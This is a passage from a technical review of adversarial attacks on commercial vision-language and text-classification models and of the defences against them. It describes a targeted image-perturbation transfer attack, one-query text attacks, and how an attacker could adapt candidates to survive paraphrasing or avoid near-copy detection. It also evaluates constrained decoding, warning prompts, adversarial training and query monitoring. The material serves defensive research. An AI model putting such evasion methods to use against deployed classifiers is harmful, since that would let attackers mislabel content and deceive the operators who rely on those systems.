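Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in free text, so there is no label to aim at. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use a second picture as the target. Their attack finds noise $\delta$ that makes the source picture $x_s$ resemble the target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ to $M$ surrogates:

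$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{D}_m\left(f_m(x_s+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{tar}})\right)$$

The distance $\mathcal{D}_m$ compares two pictures using one vector for each whole picture. It also sorts the vectors of small image patches into ten clusters and matches the clusters of the two pictures. During the search, the attack varies brightness and colour so that the noise doesn't depend on how one surrogate processes images. The five surrogates are open models, and three of them are versions of CLIP. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

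To measure success, Jia and colleagues ask the victim to describe both the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rates how similar the two descriptions are, and a rating of at least 0.5 counts as a success. In August 2026, they tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five commercial models:

| Victim | Jia and colleagues | Better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
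| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

These rates are higher than TDOA's 32% to 51% on older language models, even though this attack has to produce a particular meaning, not just any change. Free-text answers therefore offer little protection when the input is an image.

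Unrelated descriptions also seem unlikely to pass the similarity rating by chance. On six slightly older commercial models, the weakest earlier attack in the comparison succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs. If GPT-4o often rated unrelated descriptions as similar, even a useless attack would score higher.

The attack sends one finished picture per try, but choosing its settings took many more queries. Jia and colleagues compared 12 combinations of settings on 100 pairs, which produced 1,200 altered pictures. Sending each one to the six older models takes about 7,200 queries. The attack averaged 85.5% on those pairs and 75.0% on the full 1,000. The two best earlier attacks also scored about ten points lower on the full set, so the smaller sample was probably easier. The tuning did not use the five newer models, so their results are the better test.

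Success rates are hard to compare when papers use different similarity thresholds. *DarkLLM* (2026) also evaluates captions, and reports that M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeds 42% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash with an average similarity of only 0.17. If no similarity is negative, the average must be at least the success rate times the threshold, so the threshold is at most about $0.17/0.42 \approx 0.4$. Jia and colleagues require 0.5, so part of any difference between the two papers' success rates comes from *DarkLLM*'s lower threshold.

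For untargeted attacks, researchers can compare the new caption with the original picture. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two and counts the attack as successful when the similarity falls below a threshold. Its attack raised the success rate from 53% to 68% on Claude 3.5 and from 59% to 67% on GPT-4o. The evaluation also averages over 41 thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single one. The success rate still needs a control using unaltered pictures, because correct captions of those may also fall below the higher thresholds.

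The attacker's choice of captioning model seems to matter little. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses captions to find the objects in a picture before altering it. Replacing GPT-4o with BLIP-2, a smaller open model, as the captioner lowered the success rate only from 55.4% to 55.3%.

For image search, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a correct match drops out of the top results. When a model has to mark the part of a picture that a phrase describes, the attack succeeds if the overlap between the old and new regions is less than half of their combined area.

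A caption can change in several ways at once, and a single similarity score doesn't distinguish them. Suppose an attack tries to turn a picture of a dog on a beach into a bus, and five attempts produce these captions:

| Caption after the attack | Text differs | Dog is gone | Bus is a real object in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puppy by the sea | yes | no | no |
| A dog beside a red bus | yes | no | yes |
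| A red bus on the sand | yes | yes | yes |
| A towel with a picture of a bus | yes | yes | no |
| A wooden boat at anchor | yes | yes | no |

The success rate is 100%, 60% or 40%, depending on the rule. The caption about the towel matters for attacks that place a visible logo in the picture, because a caption that mentions a printed bus may be a correct description of the logo. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) therefore uses a judge that separates real objects from printed motifs. The paper reuses images made to fool classifiers, unchanged, on open vision-language models such as LLaVA. The target appeared as a real object in 30% of captions for ordinary photos and 41% for infrared images. With object-recognition questions, the rates were 23% and 47%.

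## Defences against attacks that need only one query

The main part of a one-query attack, the search for a better wording, runs on the attacker's own computer, where the victim model's operator can't interfere. The operator sees only the ordinary texts that the attacker sends to get labels for a surrogate model and, later, one altered version of each text. The operator can therefore act only on the answers the model may give, the text before the model reads it, the model itself, and the stream of incoming queries.

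### Forcing the answer onto a list

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally chooses each one from its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding rules out every token that can't lead to an allowed answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write one step as

$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\left[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})\right]}{Z_t}$$

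Here $P$ is the model's own probability for token $s_t$ after $s_{<t}$, $V_C$ is the set of tokens still allowed, and $Z_t$ is their total probability. Dividing by $Z_t$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. If the list contains "very positive" and "very negative", the program allows only "positive" or "negative" after "very". Many commercial services offer a similar function called structured output. The developer sends a schema, which might require a single field called "emotion" with one of six values.

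Suppose a model must label "The parcel came late but the note was lovely" with Joy or Sadness, and each word is one token:

| Next word | Model's own probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointed | 0.40 | – |
| Happy | 0.30 | – |
| Joy | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Sadness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| all others | 0.18 | – |

The model would most likely answer "Disappointed" without the constraint, but that label isn't on the list, so it answers "Joy" instead. An attacker can no longer count a change from "Joy" to "Happy" as a success, and the operator's software never receives a label that it can't process.

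Restricting the output to listed labels has little effect on a model that already returns them. If the model always picks the most probable token and those tokens already spell a listed label, removing the other tokens doesn't change the answer. The restriction can therefore affect the attack success rate only on texts where the original or the altered version would otherwise have received an unlisted label. Such texts are probably very rare for current commercial models, which seldom return unlisted labels. They are more common for small open models.

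A schema that allows any number of labels from a list still lets the answer vary in length. An operator can fix the length by asking for a yes or no on every label, although the attacker can still turn a yes into a no. This kind of schema can't be used for translation, because translations aren't chosen from a fixed list.

Most importantly, the constraint still allows a wrong label from the list. TDOA changed 43% to 51% of the answers of ordinary film-review classifiers, which already had closed label sets. Research on other structured tasks also shows that a valid answer can be wrong. In Chavan's (2026) *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, constrained decoding raised the share of answers that fit the schema from 79–93% to 100% in five small models, but content errors remained. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) describes a constrained model that turned a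 request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid calendar entry of 180 minutes.

### What a closed list does to accuracy and confidence

The best evidence on classification comes from Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*. They tested open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. The table gives the average accuracy of nine models, leaving out two small Llama models:

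| Form of the answer | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Label as plain text | 72.4% | 72.3% |
| Label in JSON, a standard data format | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| Letter standing for the label | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Letter in JSON | 68.6% | 68.3% |

The constraint lowers the score by less than one point in every row. Replacing the labels with letters lowers it by three to six points, so full names are the better choice for an operator unless speed matters more.

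*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that a constraint can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the expected format stay the same and the correct answer is allowed. In that case, the constraint divides the correct answer's probability by the product of the $Z_t$, none of which is greater than one. In the parcel example, if the right label is Joy, its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.83.

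The proof's conditions often fail in practice, so it doesn't contradict the losses. Some of the models Cook and Song tested began with "Answer:" or a bullet point when unconstrained. A program can easily find the label in such an answer, but a strict constraint forbids the opening and forces the model to choose among tokens to which it gave very low probability. The constraint also does harm if it stops a model from reasoning before it answers.

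Operators who rent a model depend on how the provider enforces the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compares answers with and without provider enforcement on 115 data-extraction tasks. With enforcement, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points across two Gemini models and GPT-5.4. The share of answers that passed the format check rose by about ten points for each Gemini model, to 96% and 87%, but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. Software that only requests a format offers an even weaker guarantee. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), some open models added explanations to as many as 10% of their labels, even with a structured-output library called Instructor. The operator's own program should therefore check every label against the list of allowed labels.

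A closed list can also make a doubtful answer look certain. In the parcel example, Joy ends up with 83%, although the model gave "Disappointed" as much probability as "Happy" and "Joy" together. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, correct this by letting words outside the list count towards the labels they resemble:

$$P_{\text{sem}}(l) \propto \sum_{v} P(v)\,\max\left(0,\ \cos(v, l) - 0.8\right)$$

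The sum runs over the model's 50 most probable tokens $v$, and $\cos(v,l)$ is the similarity between the embeddings of $v$ and label $l$. If "Happy" has a similarity of 0.9 to Joy, and "Disappointed" has the same similarity to Sadness, Joy falls from 83% to about 53%. On GoEmotions, the method cut the average gap between a small Qwen model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.57 to 0.07.

This matters for defence because altered texts often end up close to a boundary between labels. An operator who sends low-confidence texts to a person for review would miss the parcel text at 83% confidence but catch it at 53%. Badhe and colleagues didn't test the method on attacked texts, so its value as a defence is a guess. The operator should also keep these scores private, since they would give an attacker the soft labels that a label-only service withholds.

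### Warning the model or rewriting the text

An altered text works because of its exact words, so an operator can try to change those words before the model classifies them. A paraphrasing defence has a language model restate each incoming text in different words with the same meaning. A warning prompt leaves the text alone and adds instructions before and after it that tell the model to watch for manipulation. Wang and colleagues tested both against TDOA with one try per text, using GPT-4o to write the paraphrases:

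| Texts | Victim | No defence | Warning prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Tweets | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Film reviews | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Tweets | Three multi-label models (average LI-ASR) | 45.6% | – | 26.4% |
| Film reviews | Three multi-label models (average LI-ASR) | 35.8% | – | 24.9% |

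Warning prompts prevented only 8% to 17% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They were originally a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A model can recognise and refuse the request in a jailbreak, but a review with three odd synonyms contains nothing to refuse. The warnings also don't identify which words the model should distrust.

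Paraphrasing did better, but its effect varied widely. It prevented 48% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o with tweets but only 13% on GPT-4.1 with film reviews. One reason may be that a faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning of the text it receives, including any meaning that the attack has changed. In the earlier example of the altered hotel review, a paraphraser might turn "The hotel was hushed and the personnel were familiar" into "The hotel was quiet, and the staff were familiar", which repairs two of the three changes but keeps "familiar".

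Paraphrasing alone can change labels. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they compared the new label with the label of the original text or with that of a paraphrased original. If they used the original text, some of the remaining "successes" would occur without any attack. For example, if paraphrasing changed the labels of 10% of unaltered texts, the defence could account for much of the 21.4% on GPT-4o. The problem is probably worse for film reviews, because a slightly weaker adjective can turn "very positive" into "positive".

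The same effect determines what the defence costs honest users, and the TDOA tests don't measure accuracy on clean text. Suppose paraphrasing lowers that accuracy by $c$ points and lowers the attack success rate by $g$ points. If all errors are equally harmful, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked texts is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

On GPT-4o with tweets, $g$ is 19.4. If paraphrasing lost two points on clean text, it would be worthwhile only when more than 9% of all incoming texts were attacks. On GPT-4.1 with film reviews, where $g$ is 6.5, the threshold would be 24%. Few services face that many attacks, so it makes more sense to paraphrase only texts with serious consequences, such as appeals against a ban. The operator could also classify both the original and the paraphrase, and send the text to a person if the labels differ. Either way, each paraphrase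 adds the cost and delay of another model call.

TDOA does not account for these defences, so the figures describe an attacker who doesn't know about them. An attacker who does could paraphrase each candidate locally and keep only those that still fool the surrogate after several rewrites. This would take more computing time but no extra queries to the victim. The paraphraser's randomness would make the search harder, but the attacker would only need a wording that survives most rewrites.

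### Correcting spelling and grammar

Grammar correction is a milder form of rewriting. To test it against CEMA, Wang and colleagues passed each text through CoEdIT-XXL, a text-editing language model, with an instruction to fix spelling and grammar and improve clarity. They chose a defence that needs no training because they couldn't retrain commercial translators. Correction made CEMA less effective on both classification and translation, but a substantial part of its effect remained. The results appear only as bar charts, without exact values.

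Spelling correction is well suited to defending against CEMA because all three of its attack methods can misspell words. In the paper's example, "I love you" becomes "I lve you", which a corrector can easily repair. TDOA mostly uses real synonyms in grammatical sentences, such as "The personnel were familiar", so a corrector would find little to fix. Correcting only the spelling should also harm clean texts less than a full paraphrase, but it can still remove information. For example, "sooooo happy" and "so happy" may need different labels in emotion classification.

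### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data and gives them their original labels. In its simplest form, it chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left[\mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\right) + \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), y_i\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $x_i$ a training text, $\tilde{x}_i$ its altered version and $y_i$ the correct label. The model learns, for instance, that a review is still positive after "quiet" becomes "hushed".

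In the VDBA tests, Wang and colleagues trained BERT classifiers in this way. The attack success rate fell from 46.2% to 23.9% on tweets and from 49.8% to 22.3% on film reviews. These relative reductions match the best result from paraphrasing, and the method doesn't slow down the trained classifier. For CEMA, they trained four BERT classifiers with and without altered texts, and again found that the altered texts weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

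The VDBA test favoured the defence because the altered training texts came from the same five methods that VDBA uses to produce its candidates (BAE, FD, HotFlip, SememePSO and TextBugger). An operator can't count on knowing an attacker's methods. A harder test would train on four of the methods and attack with the fifth, or with a different kind of attack such as Q-FAKER, which rewrites half the text. Even with training on all five methods, the attack was still half as successful as before, though some of the texts that succeeded may have changed so much in meaning that the new label was right.

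Altered texts can also teach the model wrong labels if their meaning has changed, as when "the staff were familiar" is labelled as praise because the original said "friendly". The operator can have people check a sample of the altered texts and discard the methods that often change the meaning. These tests also don't report accuracy on ordinary texts, so it isn't clear how much accuracy, if any, was lost in making the model more robust. Developers who only rent GPT-4o or a translation service usually can't use this defence, since they don't control how the provider trains the model.

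### Looking for near-copies among the queries

Attacks that search by querying the victim send many versions of the same input. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects this pattern in images. It reduces each incoming image to a small set of hashes, which are short codes computed from samples of the image's content. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes and unrelated images share few, so the detector flags any new image that shares more than a set number with an earlier one. The hashes can't be reversed, which makes it hard for an attacker to design changes that avoid a match.

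The detector usually raised an alarm after two to six queries against five image attacks that normally take thousands. One of the five, which starts from a different picture, took longer to detect, up to about 40 queries on average. When the service rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded, even if the attacker kept switching accounts.

Li and colleagues' method relies on multi-query attacks having to send at least two similar images. A one-query attack sends only the finished image, so there is no earlier image to match it with. They leave surrogate attacks to other defences, mainly adversarial training, and leave extending the method to language for future work.

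Near-copies are also harder to define in text. A simple detector might compare sequences of three words. The hotel review has seven of them, and this is how many survive TDOA's changes:

| Version | Sequences shared with the original |
|---|---|
| "friendly" becomes "familiar" | 6 of 7 |
| "staff" also becomes "personnel" | 4 of 7 |
| "quiet" also becomes "hushed" | 1 of 7 |

Replacing three words with synonyms in a nine-word text is enough to hide the match from a detector that compares wording. Comparing embeddings would still find it, but might also match an honest review of another quiet hotel. Longer texts are easier to match because more of their wording stays the same. Ordinary traffic also contains many legitimate near-copies, such as delivery notices, quoted replies and reposted jokes, so a text detector would need a higher similarity threshold or a way to recognise common templates.

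One-query attacks sometimes give the operator a pair of texts, the original and its altered version. TDOA takes its 50 auxiliary texts from the texts under attack, so the operator gets 50 pairs if the attacker later sends altered versions of them. That is 2.5% of a 2,000-text campaign. The attacker can avoid this by leaving those texts out or by using other texts of the same kind as auxiliaries. A pair also appears if the attacker first checks the original's label, and variants that allow five or ten tries per text produce groups of similar texts. A detector of similar texts is therefore still useful for limiting an attacker to one real try.

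### What the set-up queries reveal

The texts that an attacker sends to train a surrogate are normal, unaltered and different from each other, so a defender cannot detect the attack from their wording. The activity of the account that sends them may be more informative. A new customer who submits 50 reviews by 50 different authors within a minute, then nothing for a week, would be unusual on a website where people tag their own posts, but the same behaviour is normal on a service that sells bulk classification.

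Rate limits don't help much against attacks that need so few queries. Wang and colleagues cite a limit of 50 messages a day for OpenAI's o1-mini, and TDOA's whole set-up would fit within one day's limit.

Even a perfect detector of set-up queries might not protect the model, because VDBA sends none and still does about as well as CEMA on language models. An operator would probably gain more from making the classifier harder to fool than from trying to detect 50 harmless-looking set-up queries.

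### A test for operators

Published success rates come from other models, label lists and texts, so an operator needs to test a defence on the system that will use it. Suppose an operator takes 400 recent texts with labels assigned by people, closes the label list in both versions of the system, and compares them with and without paraphrasing. The results might look like this:

| Measurement | No paraphrasing | With paraphrasing |
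|---|---|---|
| Clean texts with the correct label | 88% | 85% |
| Clean texts whose label changes on a second run | 2% | 6% |
| Labels changed by random synonyms | 9% | 10% |
| Labels changed by the attack | 36% | 24% |
| Labels changed by the attack although people keep the original label | 18% | 11% |

The attack success rate falls by 12 points, but people confirm only seven of those points as errors. Accuracy on clean text falls by three points. By the formula above, paraphrasing every text would prevent more errors than it causes only if more than 30% of the traffic consisted of attacks. With 400 texts, a rate of 18% has a margin of error of about four points, so telling two similar defences apart requires a larger sample.

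The repeated runs should go through the whole system, because a paraphraser can produce a different text each time. The random edits should change the text as much as the attack does, and people should check both kinds of altered text without knowing which is which. Otherwise the operator can't tell whether the attack finds more real errors than random edits do.

The test should also use an attack adapted to the defence. If the defence is paraphrasing, the attack should run each candidate through the same paraphraser before choosing one. Tests of adversarial training should include at least one attack method that was not used in the training. An operator who rents the model should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the version, because an attack can work much better on one version than another, as TDOA did on GPT-4.1.
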